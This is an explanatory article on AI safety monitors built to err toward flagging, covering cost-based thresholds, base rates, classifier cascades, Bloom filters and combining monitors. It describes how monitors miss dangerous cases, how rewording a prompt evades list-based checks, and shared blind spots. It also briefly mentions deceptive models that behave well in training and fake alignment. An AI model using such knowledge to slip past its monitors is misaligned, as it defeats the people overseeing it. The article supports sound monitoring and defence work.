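# AI safety monitors designed with one-sided error

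## What a one-sided monitor is and why it is built

A one-sided monitor is an automated check on an AI system that almost never passes a dangerous case but, as a result, flags many harmless ones. Depending on its design, it examines what users type, what the model writes, the numerical activity inside the model, or the actions the model takes on a computer. AI companies add such checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable against people who deliberately try to defeat it. They accept the false alarms because a missed danger can do far more harm. A student whose chemistry question is blocked loses a few minutes, while someone who gets help with a biological weapon could kill a great many people.

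Most of these monitors contain a classifier, a trained model that gives each case a score for how likely it is to be dangerous. The score settles nothing until someone chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the monitor flags the case. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a typical design from Google DeepMind. Their classifier is a probe, a very small model that reads the internal activations of Gemini, Google's language model, as Gemini processes a request. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can take some protective step instead of simply carrying on with the answer. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more cases of every sort, so there are always four outcomes to count:

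| | The case is dangerous | The case is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags it | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| The monitor passes it | Miss | Correct pass |

Statisticians call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Precision and the false-alarm rate are easily confused, but they have different denominators, so a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and very low precision when danger is rare.

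One example is the classifier in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic that runs commands on a user's computer. In the agent's "auto mode", the classifier approves or blocks the riskier commands in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and it passed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52. With only 52 cases, each one changes the miss rate by nearly two percentage points. A monitor designed to err toward caution may still miss some dangerous actions, so "one-sided" is often a matter of degree.

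### Construction and tuning

A monitor is one-sided by construction if the way it works rules out a miss. The crudest example flags everything, so its miss rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 100%. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, does much better because it flags every listed item and only occasionally flags an unlisted one. But its guarantee covers only listed items, so it can miss a dangerous item that nobody put on the list.

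A monitor is one-sided by tuning if its builders have set the threshold low enough that misses are rare in tests. The miss rate is measured on particular test cases, so it need not be zero or stay the same on other cases. Every classifier in this section is one-sided in this way. In a post about limiting what its agents can reach, Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and contrasts such defenses with enforced boundaries, such as sandboxes and virtual machines, which restrict what an agent can do. Hard boundaries can also fail if built badly, and Anthropic reports in the same post that many of its most surprising security failures happened at such boundaries. But a flaw in a boundary is a bug that an engineer can find and fix, whereas a tuned classifier can miss cases even when it works exactly as designed.

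### The cost rule

The standard answer to how low the threshold should go comes from decision theory. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives it in the form that machine-learning researchers use, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose an exchange between a user and a model has probability p of being dangerous. Let C_miss be the cost of passing a dangerous exchange and C_alarm the cost of flagging a harmless one, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the exchange has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap when

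(1 − p) × C_alarm ≤ p × C_miss

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_alarm ≤ p × (C_alarm + C_miss), and so the monitor should flag when

p ≥ C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the usual default for classifiers. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%. If it is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

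That last figure means flagging an exchange that is almost certainly fine. Elkan argues that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, and gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment which is probably legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use the example of airport security, where searching an innocent passenger does little harm compared with letting a bomb onto a flight. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic likewise says it deliberately sets the classifiers around its Claude models to trigger on requests that it knows are likely to be benign. It calls this band of requests a safety margin.

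Nothing in the rule favors caution as such. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and the ratio can run the other way. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, compares two classifiers from ordinary internet security. One decides whether a person who has lost access to an account may have it back, and since letting in a hacker is unacceptable, it should turn away some rightful owners. The other is Gmail's spam filter, which Google biased in the opposite direction, because people hate losing a real email and don't much mind deleting the odd piece of spam. It sent 0.05% of good mail to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam through. (Bursztein calls a hacker's break-in a "false positive", because in account recovery the "positive" result is granting access. The labels depend on what the classifier is looking for, so it is safer to ask what each error does.)

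Applying the rule is harder than deriving it. The builder has to decide how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, that ratio is a judgment. The rule also requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Elkan notes that some common classifiers rank cases in roughly the right order but give scores that are far too extreme, in which case the builder does better to find a working threshold by experiment.

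Training data can distort the score in another way. Because dangerous cases are rare, a developer might train a classifier on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless ones. Its scores then reflect a base rate (the share of all cases that are dangerous) of one half. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them to the real base rate, provided that dangerous and harmless cases each look the way they did in training. For a classifier trained half and half, the correction multiplies the odds from the score by the real odds of danger. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one exchange in a million is dangerous, the corrected odds are 99 to a million, or roughly one in 10,000. A score of 0.5 corrects to one in a million, which is the threshold when a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm. This seemingly extreme threshold is therefore 0.5 on the classifier's uncorrected scale, because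 the rarity of danger offsets the severity of a miss.

A developer can consider a miss far worse than a false alarm and still give the false-alarm rate more weight when choosing a threshold, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in a million is an attack, a developer who thought a single miss was about 100,000 times as bad as a single false alarm would choose that weighting. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity one twenty-fifth of the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

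The weights affected both error rates. An earlier version gave the miss rate only a fiftieth of the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic. With those weights, the probe design eventually selected missed 16.7% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.21% of ordinary short ones. With the final weights, the same design missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%.

### Why most flags are false

Take a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and give it a monitor that catches all 10. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 500,000 harmless exchanges. Ten real cases among 500,010 flags is about 1 in 50,000. Cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.05%, and there are still about 5,000 false alarms, so that 1 flag in roughly 500 is real. In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

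precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

and when b is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny too. For half the flags to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in a million.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, with two attempted intrusions that leave traces in ten records each. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. Catching only 70% of those 20 records would lower that figure to 58%. But raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, and then, Axelsson wrote,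 "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful an alarm can be.

The rarity of harmful exchanges can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the example with 10 million exchanges, 99.9999% are harmless, so a company could switch its monitor off and still truthfully report that 99.9999% of the exchanges it let through were safe. The miss rate is needed to tell whether the monitor catches anything.

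By the cost rule, the monitor is worth running even with a precision of 1 in 50,000. If each false alarm does one unit of harm and each miss does a million, the monitor causes 500,000 units of harm a day and prevents 10 million. It would stop being worthwhile if a miss did less than 50,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. This calculation assumes that every false alarm in a day does the same harm, which is doubtful when a person has to read the alarms. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn quickly to ignore them all, in which case the real ones would be missed too.

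### What happens after a flag

So far we have treated the harm from a false alarm as fixed. In practice, it depends on what the system does with a flagged case, and developers have some choice about that.

The harshest common response is refusal, which leaves the user with no answer. A milder one is fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers this far better for the user than an outright refusal. A system can also pause and wait for a person, or escalate the case to a stronger monitor or a human reviewer for a decision. Bursztein recommends human review for high-stakes cases in which the classifier's confidence is low.

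Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method, then continues working. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user, or ends the session if there is no user to ask. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, which in Anthropic's view makes false alarms "survivable" over a long task.

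The cost rule shows how much room this creates. Its full version, which Ling and Sheng also derive, allows for the fact that a correct alarm may leave some harm in place. What counts then is the harm that the response averts:

p ≥ C_alarm / (C_alarm + harm averted)

Suppose refusing a harmless request does one unit of harm to the user, and refusing a dangerous one prevents a million units. The threshold for refusing is then about a one-in-a-million chance that the request is dangerous. If the monitor instead switches to a weaker model that harms the harmless user a tenth as much but still gives an attacker half of the help, the threshold drops to about one in five million. A milder response justifies a lower threshold as long as it reduces the harm from false alarms by a larger proportion than it reduces protection. A fallback model nearly as dangerous as the original would fail that test.

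Escalating to another automated check can disrupt harmless users even less, because they may never notice it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built at Anthropic to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier about three times its size. The researchers set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage. Refusing that much traffic would make a product nearly unusable, but the first stage only escalates exchanges and doesn't refuse any. A later version, which uses a probe as its first stage, would have refused 0.05% of real traffic when the researchers ran it silently alongside the live product.

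Adding a second check can raise the miss rate but never lower it, because a cascade blocks a case only if every stage flags it. In auto mode, the second stage, which reasons at length before deciding, cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real dangerous actions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A developer who reports the first stage's miss rate as that of the whole system understates how often such a system misses dangerous actions.

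### The catastrophe detector in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have a more theoretical use for the idea. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical setup with two parts: a powerful engineering assistant, M, that suggests an action for any project it receives, and a "catastrophe detector", C, that flags a suggestion if it would lead to large-scale harm.

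ARC assumes two things about C. The first is that C has a reasonable chance of catching anything M might produce that people would consider a catastrophe. ARC wants to estimate the probability that M would ever trigger C, even where that probability is too small to show up in billions of trials, and then train M to reduce it. For that purpose, C only needs to catch some catastrophes of each kind. ARC does not plan to use C to filter M's outputs, because checking every output might cost too much and in some emergencies there might be no safe action to fall back on. The danger is a kind of catastrophe that C has no chance of recognizing, if M knows that C can't recognize it.

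The other assumption is that some useful version of M almost never triggers C. The scheme fails without it. If C flagged every ambitious bridge design, training M to avoid C would produce an assistant that designs no ambitious bridges. ARC also hopes to distinguish a harmless model from a deceptive one, which behaves well in training but would cause harm later, by the deceptive model's higher rate of catastrophic suggestions. False alarms would hide that difference if harmless models triggered C by accident more often than deceptive ones slipped up. An earlier essay by Paul Christiano, *Learning with catastrophes*, relied on a similar assumption, that some way of behaving is never catastrophic whatever happens in the world. One commenter found it "somewhat strong".

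ARC says it does not know how to build a detector with both properties. Its default plan is to have a weaker but trusted model examine M's suggestions, giving it extra time to think and letting it question M and run experiments. The weaker model could also conservatively flag any part of a suggestion it did not understand. This would help with the first assumption but make the second harder to satisfy, because the more M's abilities exceed the weaker model's, the more of M's good work the weaker model will fail to understand.

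## Bloom filters: no misses because the list is known

Burton Howard Bloom described the Bloom filter in 1970, when computer memory was scarce, as a way to check whether an item is on a list without storing the list. One of his examples was a program that hyphenates words. Simple rules handle about 90% of a 500,000-word dictionary, and the other 10% need a slow lookup on disk. If the program keeps a compact summary of these exceptions in memory, it can skip the disk for most of the words that follow the rules. The summary may wrongly include a few of those words, which causes some unnecessary disk reads, but it must never leave out an exception.

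### How the filter works

The filter consists of a row of m bits, all 0 at the start, and k hash functions. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any item, such as a web address, into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same item. Here, the number is a position in the row. To add an item, the program computes the item's k positions and sets the bits there to 1, leaving any that are already 1 unchanged. To look up an item, the program computes its k positions again and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the item is not on the list. If all are 1, the program treats the item as listed.

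Suppose the row has 12 bits and the program uses three hash functions. One dangerous address has positions 2, 5 and 9, and another has positions 5, 7 and 11. After the program adds both, bits 2, 5, 7, 9 and 11 are 1. A harmless address with positions 2, 6 and 9 passes because bit 6 is still 0. But a harmless address with positions 2, 7 and 11 causes a false alarm, because the two dangerous addresses together set all three of its bits.

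A listed item always matches, however full the row gets, because adding an item sets all of its bits to 1, no later step turns a bit back to 0, and looking the item up always leads to the same positions. This is also why nobody can delete an item from a basic Bloom filter without risking a miss. Clearing bit 5 to remove the first dangerous address would make the program miss the second, which shares that bit.

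The false-alarm rate takes a short calculation. Adding n items means setting a bit kn times, each time at an effectively random position. A given bit escapes one such step with probability 1 − 1/m and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is about e^(−kn/m). The share of bits that are 1 is therefore about 1 − e^(−kn/m). An unlisted item causes a false alarm only if all k of its bits are 1, so

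false-alarm rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per listed item and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. About 50.3% of the bits are therefore 1, and 0.503 to the seventh power is about 0.008, so roughly 0.8% of unlisted items cause a false alarm. At 10 bits per item, a list of a million web addresses fits into 1.25 megabytes. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) gives the best number of hash functions as (m/n) × ln 2, which is 6.9 here. When the number of hash functions is optimal, each extra bit per item multiplies the false-alarm rate by about 0.62, and 20 bits per item would lower it to about 1 in 15,000.

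The size of the row affects only false alarms. If the row were far too small for its list, nearly every bit would be 1, and the filter would behave almost like the crude monitor that flags everything. The false-alarm rate is the same for every kind of unlisted item, because the hash functions send similar items to unrelated positions. An unlisted address one letter away from a listed one is no more likely to match than any other unlisted address. This assumes that nobody is choosing items to cause false alarms, which someone who knows the hash functions could do. But a harmless item that happens to match will match every time someone looks it up, so a popular one can cause many false alarms.

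These false alarms matter little if a Bloom filter doesn't make the final decision. Mitzenmacher (2018) notes in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* that the filter usually serves as a first step before a more demanding check. The program stops if the lookup finds a 0 and consults the full list if it finds only 1s. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and few listed items among the lookups, it needs the full list about once in every 120 lookups. The final answer is always right. Unlike the second classifier in a cascade, an exact check of the list never wrongly clears an item that the filter flagged.

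### Lists of malicious web addresses

Early versions of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome, used a Bloom filter in this way. Google's Safe Browsing service keeps lists of web addresses that host malware or phishing pages, which trick people into giving away passwords. The full lists would take up too much memory on each user's device, so the browser stored the filter instead and contacted Google's server only when an address matched. *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux, 2015) reports that Chromium stopped using the Bloom filter in September 2012.

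Its replacement is a compressed table. For each dangerous address, Google computes a 256-bit hash and puts only the first 32 bits, the prefix, on the list. Hess (2011), the engineer who added the table to Chromium, observed in *PrefixSet as an alternate to BloomFilter for safe-browsing* that the sorted prefixes were about 8,000 apart on average, so the browser could save space by storing the gaps as 16-bit numbers. To see why Google made the switch, Gerbet and colleagues built both structures. The table took 1.3 megabytes and the Bloom filter took 3. The table was slower to search, and it would have been larger than the filter if Google had kept 64 bits of each hash. But Google changes its lists constantly, and the table is much easier to update.

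The switch introduced no misses, because the table contains the prefix of every listed address. A harmless address matches only if the first 32 bits of its hash are the same as those of a listed address. Google's malware and phishing lists held about 630,000 of the 4.3 billion possible prefixes when Gerbet and colleagues counted them, so the chance of a false match was about 1 in 6,800 for each hash. When there is a match, the browser sends the prefix to Google, gets back every full hash that begins with it, and compares them with the address's full hash. More than 99% of the addresses that Chrome checks match nothing and load at once, according to Google (2022).

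The absence of misses therefore comes from having a list and keeping some trace of every entry, with or without a Bloom filter. But neither structure protects against an address that Google hasn't listed, and once Google lists a page, its owner can move it to a new address. Chrome partly deals with this by looking up several shortened forms of each address. For evil.example.com/blah, it also looks up evil.example.com/, example.com/blah and example.com/. If Google has listed example.com/, every page and subdomain there matches, including any that the attacker creates later.

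A new domain still gets through. By 2024, most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes, according to Google (2024), while browsers updated their local lists every 30 to 60 minutes. A browser could therefore catch every address on its list and still let its user open many dangerous pages. Google responded by making Chrome check addresses in real time, by default, against a list on Google's server. If the server repeatedly fails to respond, Chrome temporarily returns to the local list. In November 2026, *Google Plans Chrome Incognito Safe Browsing Security Fix* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Google was still developing real-time checks for the Incognito and Guest modes.

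Even an up-to-date list contains only sites that Google has confirmed to be unsafe. For other sites, Google's optional Enhanced Protection mode uses machine-learning models to look for signs of danger. Unlike a list lookup, these models can make both kinds of error. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Chrome now shows a pop-up for suspicious sites and a full-screen warning for dangerous ones. A doubtful case can therefore interrupt the user less than a clear one.

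### Learned Bloom filters

A learned Bloom filter combines a classifier with a list. Kraska and colleagues proposed it to save memory. If the items on the list share a pattern, a small model that recognizes it may take less space than storing several bits per item.

The classifier alone could catch every listed item if its threshold were set at the lowest score of any of them. But Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii point out that this is likely to cause too many false alarms unless the classifier is very good. A single listed item that looks ordinary to the classifier would lower the threshold for everything else.

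The learned Bloom filter keeps a higher threshold and stores the listed items that score below it in an ordinary Bloom filter, called the backup filter. After training the classifier and choosing the threshold, the builder finds these items by running the classifier on the whole list. To look an item up, the program computes its score and flags it if the score is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, the program checks the backup filter and flags the item if it matches. Every listed item either scores high enough or is in the backup filter, so the program can't miss one. This is true even if the classifier is terrible, although the backup filter would then have to hold most of the list.

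Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, derives the false-alarm rate. If the classifier flags a share f_C of unlisted items, and the backup filter has a false-alarm rate of f_B, then the total is

f = f_C + (1 − f_C) × f_B

In one of Mitzenmacher's illustrations, the classifier flags half of the listed items and 1% of the unlisted ones. With 8 bits of memory per listed item, an ordinary Bloom filter has a false-alarm rate of 2.14%. If the classifier takes up 3 of those bits, the backup filter gets the other 5. The backup filter holds only the half of the list that the classifier misses, so it has 10 bits for each item it holds, which gives the false-alarm rate of about 0.8% calculated above. The combined false-alarm rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0082, or 1.81%.

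This design's weakness is that f_C depends on what people look up. Mitzenmacher shows this with a list of 1,000 numbers below a million. Half are chosen at random between 1,000 and 2,000, and the other half come from the whole range. The classifier flags everything between 1,000 and 2,000, and the backup filter holds the rest of the list. If people look up all unlisted numbers equally often, Mitzenmacher puts f_C at about 0.0002, and a similar rate for the backup filter brings the total to 0.0004. If people look up only numbers below 100,000, those between 1,000 and 2,000 make up ten times as large a share of lookups, so f_C rises tenfold and the total rises to 0.0022. (About 500 unlisted numbers lie between 1,000 and 2,000, so f_C should be about 0.0005 at first and 0.005 afterwards, but the increase is still tenfold.) The filter is unchanged and still catches every listed number.

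A false-alarm rate measured in tests is reliable only if later lookups resemble the test ones. Mitzenmacher thought this could be especially a problem in security, where the harmless items people check are likely to resemble the listed ones. The same concern applies to AI monitors. A classifier trained to recognize dangerous questions about viruses may flag many of a virologist's harmless questions, even if it rarely flags anything in ordinary conversations.

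Mitzenmacher's improved version, the "sandwiched" learned Bloom filter, puts another Bloom filter in front of the classifier. This front filter holds the whole list. An item that doesn't match it passes immediately, while an item that does match goes on to the classifier and, if its score is low, to the backup filter. Listed items always match the front filter, so there are still no misses. If the front filter has a false-alarm rate of f_A, the total becomes

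f = f_A × [f_C + (1 − f_C) × f_B]

Without the front filter, the total false-alarm rate cannot fall below f_C, however much memory the backup filter has. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of unlisted items and recognizes half of the listed ones, and the filters have 10 bits per listed item in addition to the classifier's own memory. If all 10 bits go to the backup filter, the false-alarm rate is about 1.01% by Mitzenmacher's calculation. Moving 4 of them to a front filter lowers it to 0.19%. The front filter also limits the effect of a change in what people look up, because it stops most unlisted items before they reach the classifier.

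Dai and Shrivastava (2019), in *Adaptive Learned Bloom Filter (Ada-BF)*, tested these designs on 485,730 web addresses, about 16% of them malicious. Their classifier used 17 features of the address itself, such as the length of the host name. Since none of the designs can miss a listed address, they compared only false alarms and memory. They also tested their own design, which requires more bits to match before it flags an address that the classifier scores as more likely to be harmless. Its false-alarm rate was a quarter of the basic learned filter's at the smallest memory size they tested and 15% of it at the largest. However, they warned that real traffic changes over time, which makes the classifier's scores less reliable.

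### Known items and new wordings

An AI monitor can have the same guarantee if the dangerous things are exact items that someone can list. For instance, an AI agent might try to open a known phishing page or install a known malicious software package. A monitor that checks every address and package against a list before the agent proceeds can't miss a listed one. An AI company probably has enough storage for full hashes, in which case it doesn't need a Bloom filter's compression and will get practically no accidental matches.

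A backup list can also catch dangerous prompts that the classifier passes. When testers find one, the developer can add it to the list at once, without waiting to retrain the classifier, and the monitor will flag that exact prompt from then on. Mitzenmacher notes that a learned Bloom filter can take in new items in the same way. Each addition makes false alarms from the backup filter a little more likely, but with full hashes the increase would be negligible.

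An attacker can usually evade a backup Bloom filter by changing one word of a listed prompt. The reworded prompt's hash is unrelated to the original's, so the filter would flag it only by accident, at its false-alarm rate. With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, the filter would miss more than 99% of the reworded prompts that got past the classifier, and a backup list of full hashes would miss all of them.

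A developer also couldn't list all the rewordings in advance. If each word in a 20-word request has one possible substitute, there are already about a million versions, not counting translations or requests split across several messages. Chrome can cover many addresses with one entry because web addresses have a fixed structure, and whoever owns a domain controls everything under it. Sentences have no such structure. Two requests can share nearly all their words when only one is dangerous, and two others can ask for the same dangerous thing in entirely different words. Only something like a classifier can recognize which requests are dangerous in these cases, so the miss rate for new wordings is essentially the classifier's miss rate.

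A backup list can therefore make test results misleading. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous test prompts, and the developer adds those 50 to the list. The monitor will now miss none on the same test, but it will still miss about 50 of the next 1,000 prompts of the same kind, so measuring its miss rate requires new prompts. Lowering the classifier's threshold until it flags all 1,000 original prompts would probably reduce misses on new prompts too, but it would also cause more false alarms.

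Another option is to list what is safe. Google added such a list in version 5 of Safe Browsing, and describes the change as a move from allowing sites by default to checking them by default. As Google's *Real Time Mode* explains, the browser keeps a list of sites that are probably harmless and asks the server about any address that isn't on it, so even a phishing site that appeared five minutes ago gets a check. The developer of an AI agent could likewise let a short list of harmless commands through and send all others to a classifier. An unfamiliar dangerous command would then always reach the classifier, although the classifier might still pass it. An accidental match is more serious with a list of safe items than with a list of dangerous ones, because it lets something skip a check. Google's design uses full hashes for the probably harmless sites and shorter prefixes for the dangerous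 ones.

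## Randomized algorithms with one-sided error, and why repeating a monitor is different

A list of harmless commands passes only what someone has put on it. A monitor could pass far more, and still never miss a harmful case, if it searched for a proof that each unfamiliar case was harmless and flagged every case for which it found none. Mathematicians have had a similar test since the 1970s for distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones (products of smaller numbers). Running that test repeatedly makes its errors as rare as anyone likes, but running an AI monitor repeatedly usually does not.

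### The Miller-Rabin test

Cryptography uses prime numbers hundreds of digits long, and checking whether a number that size is prime by trying every possible divisor would take far too long. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) describes a fast alternative based on earlier work by Gary Miller.

The test relies on the fact that if n is prime and b is any smaller positive whole number, dividing b^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, without revealing its factors. For example, dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime (it is 7 × 13). Rabin calls 2 a "witness" that 91 is composite. But 9 is not a witness, because dividing 9^90 by 91 leaves 1, just as it would if 91 were prime. The test also checks some smaller powers of b, because a few composite numbers leave a remainder of 1 for every b that shares no factor with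 them.

Each round picks b at random. If any round finds a witness, the program reports "composite", which is always correct. If no round does, it reports "prime", which may be wrong. Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at most a quarter of the possible values of b are not witnesses. (For 91, 18 of the 90 possible values are not.) A composite number therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and k independent rounds with probability at most 4^(−k). For 30 rounds, that is less than one in a billion billion, which Rabin considered small compared with how often computers malfunction.

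Computer scientists group problems by the kind of error that fast randomized algorithms make on them. A yes-or-no problem is in the class RP if some fast randomized algorithm always answers "no" when the truth is no, and answers "yes" at least half the time when the truth is yes. The class co-RP is defined the same way, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Rabin's test shows that "Is this number composite?" is in RP and "Is this number prime?" is in co-RP.

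A monitor that can't miss is a co-RP algorithm for the question "Is this case dangerous?" To see Rabin's test as such a monitor, let the primes be the dangerous cases and the composites the harmless ones. The monitor passes a number only when it has found a witness, which proves that the number is harmless, and flags all others. It never passes a prime, so it has no misses. Its false alarms are composites for which it happened to pick no witness. Extra rounds give it more chances to clear these, and they can't cause a miss, because a prime has no witnesses to find. (If composites were the dangerous cases, the same test would have no false alarms, and extra rounds would reduce its misses.)

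Extra rounds also fix low precision. About 1 in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime. If every composite passed each round with the maximum probability of 1/4, one round would produce about 86 false alarms for each prime, and only about 1% of flags would be correct. After ten rounds, more than 99.9% of flags would be correct.

Rabin's bound applies to each composite number separately, so there are no composites that the test gets wrong most of the time. This depends on choosing b at random. *Primality Testing Revisited*, which describes experience with the computer algebra system Axiom, cites a 29-digit composite number that passes the test for every b in a fixed set. A program that used only this set would report the number as prime on every run.

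A long enough fixed set does work. In 1976, Miller showed that trying every b up to a certain limit always exposes a composite number if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Levent Alpöge proved the necessary form in November 2026 using Anthropic's Claude, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a machine check found no errors. Miller's version is therefore always right, but for a 300-digit number it may need to try about a million values of b, so 30 random ones remain far more practical.

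### Repeating a monitor that has no proofs

A classifier passes an exchange because its score is low, which doesn't prove that the exchange is safe. Running the same classifier on the same exchange again normally gives the same score, so it adds no information. A miss rate of 5% is an average over many dangerous cases, and it usually means that the classifier misses the same 5% of cases on every run, rather than having a 5% chance of missing any given case each time. A language model used as a monitor may give different answers on different runs, but repetition helps only with the cases where its answer varies.

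Repeating a randomized algorithm can reduce errors even when its answers come without proofs, if each run has an independent chance of being right. The class BPP covers problems that a fast randomized algorithm can answer with at most a one-third chance of error on any input, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Taking the majority answer from many runs makes both kinds of error very rare. To get a similar benefit from monitoring, a developer needs several monitors that make different mistakes and a rule for combining their verdicts.

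Suppose three monitors each have a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one monitor | 5% | 2% |
| Flag if any of the three flags | 0.0125% | 5.9% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

If any one flag is enough, a dangerous case gets through only when all three monitors miss it, which has a probability of 0.05³. A harmless case avoids a false alarm only when all three pass it, which has a probability of 0.98³, or 94.1%. In general, k independent monitors with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f give

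any one flags: misses = m^k, false alarms = 1 − (1 − f)^k

all must flag: misses = 1 − (1 − m)^k, false alarms = f^k

Rabin's primality test clears a number as soon as any round finds a witness that it is composite, and flags it as probably prime only if no round finds one. This rule never causes a miss, because no round can clear a prime. Applying the same rule to three classifiers nearly triples the miss rate, because each one might clear a dangerous case by mistake. A cascade of classifiers, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, also uses this rule.

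### Shared blind spots

The figures in the table assume that monitors fail independently, but real ones may not. Suppose that each monitor misses 50 of every 1,000 dangerous cases, and that 10 of those 50 are missed by every monitor, perhaps because they are in a language that none of them handles well. If the remaining misses are independent, flagging a case whenever any of three monitors flags it gives a miss rate of 1.007%, about 80 times the figure in the table. Using ten monitors doesn't bring the miss rate below 1%, and if their false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate rises to 18%.

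The same arithmetic applies to any set of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is one in 10 billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for aligning AI models, asking which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Three techniques fit easily into companies' existing training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior. The comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on argument instead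 of experiments. It also leaves out monitoring, so it can't show how often monitors fail together.

Their advice does carry over, though. They suggest researchers should often favor a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. If we combine one of the monitors above, which misses 5% of dangerous cases, with a completely different monitor that independently misses 15%, together they miss 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. That is lower than any number of the original monitors could achieve.

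In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) accidentally found a blind spot shared by two leading language models. Xu was building a test of whether a monitor could tell a customer's own data from someone else's, and wanted to be sure that the values themselves didn't reveal the answer. Both models checked all 40 topics in the test and approved every one. But in 25 of the 28 pairs of values that had a natural order, the other person's value was larger or later, so a monitor could beat chance by always suspecting the larger or later one. A simple statistical test revealed the pattern, and correcting it overturned three of Xu's findings.

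### Dangers that a single transcript cannot show

Monitors can also miss the same failure because they all read the same transcript, and the transcript doesn't contain the information needed to detect it. Suppose a customer asks a company's AI assistant for the delivery address on file, and the assistant gives another customer's address. This is a serious leak, but the transcript may look exactly like a normal one. To detect the leak, a monitor needs something to compare the transcript with, such as a second run in which the other customer's data is different.

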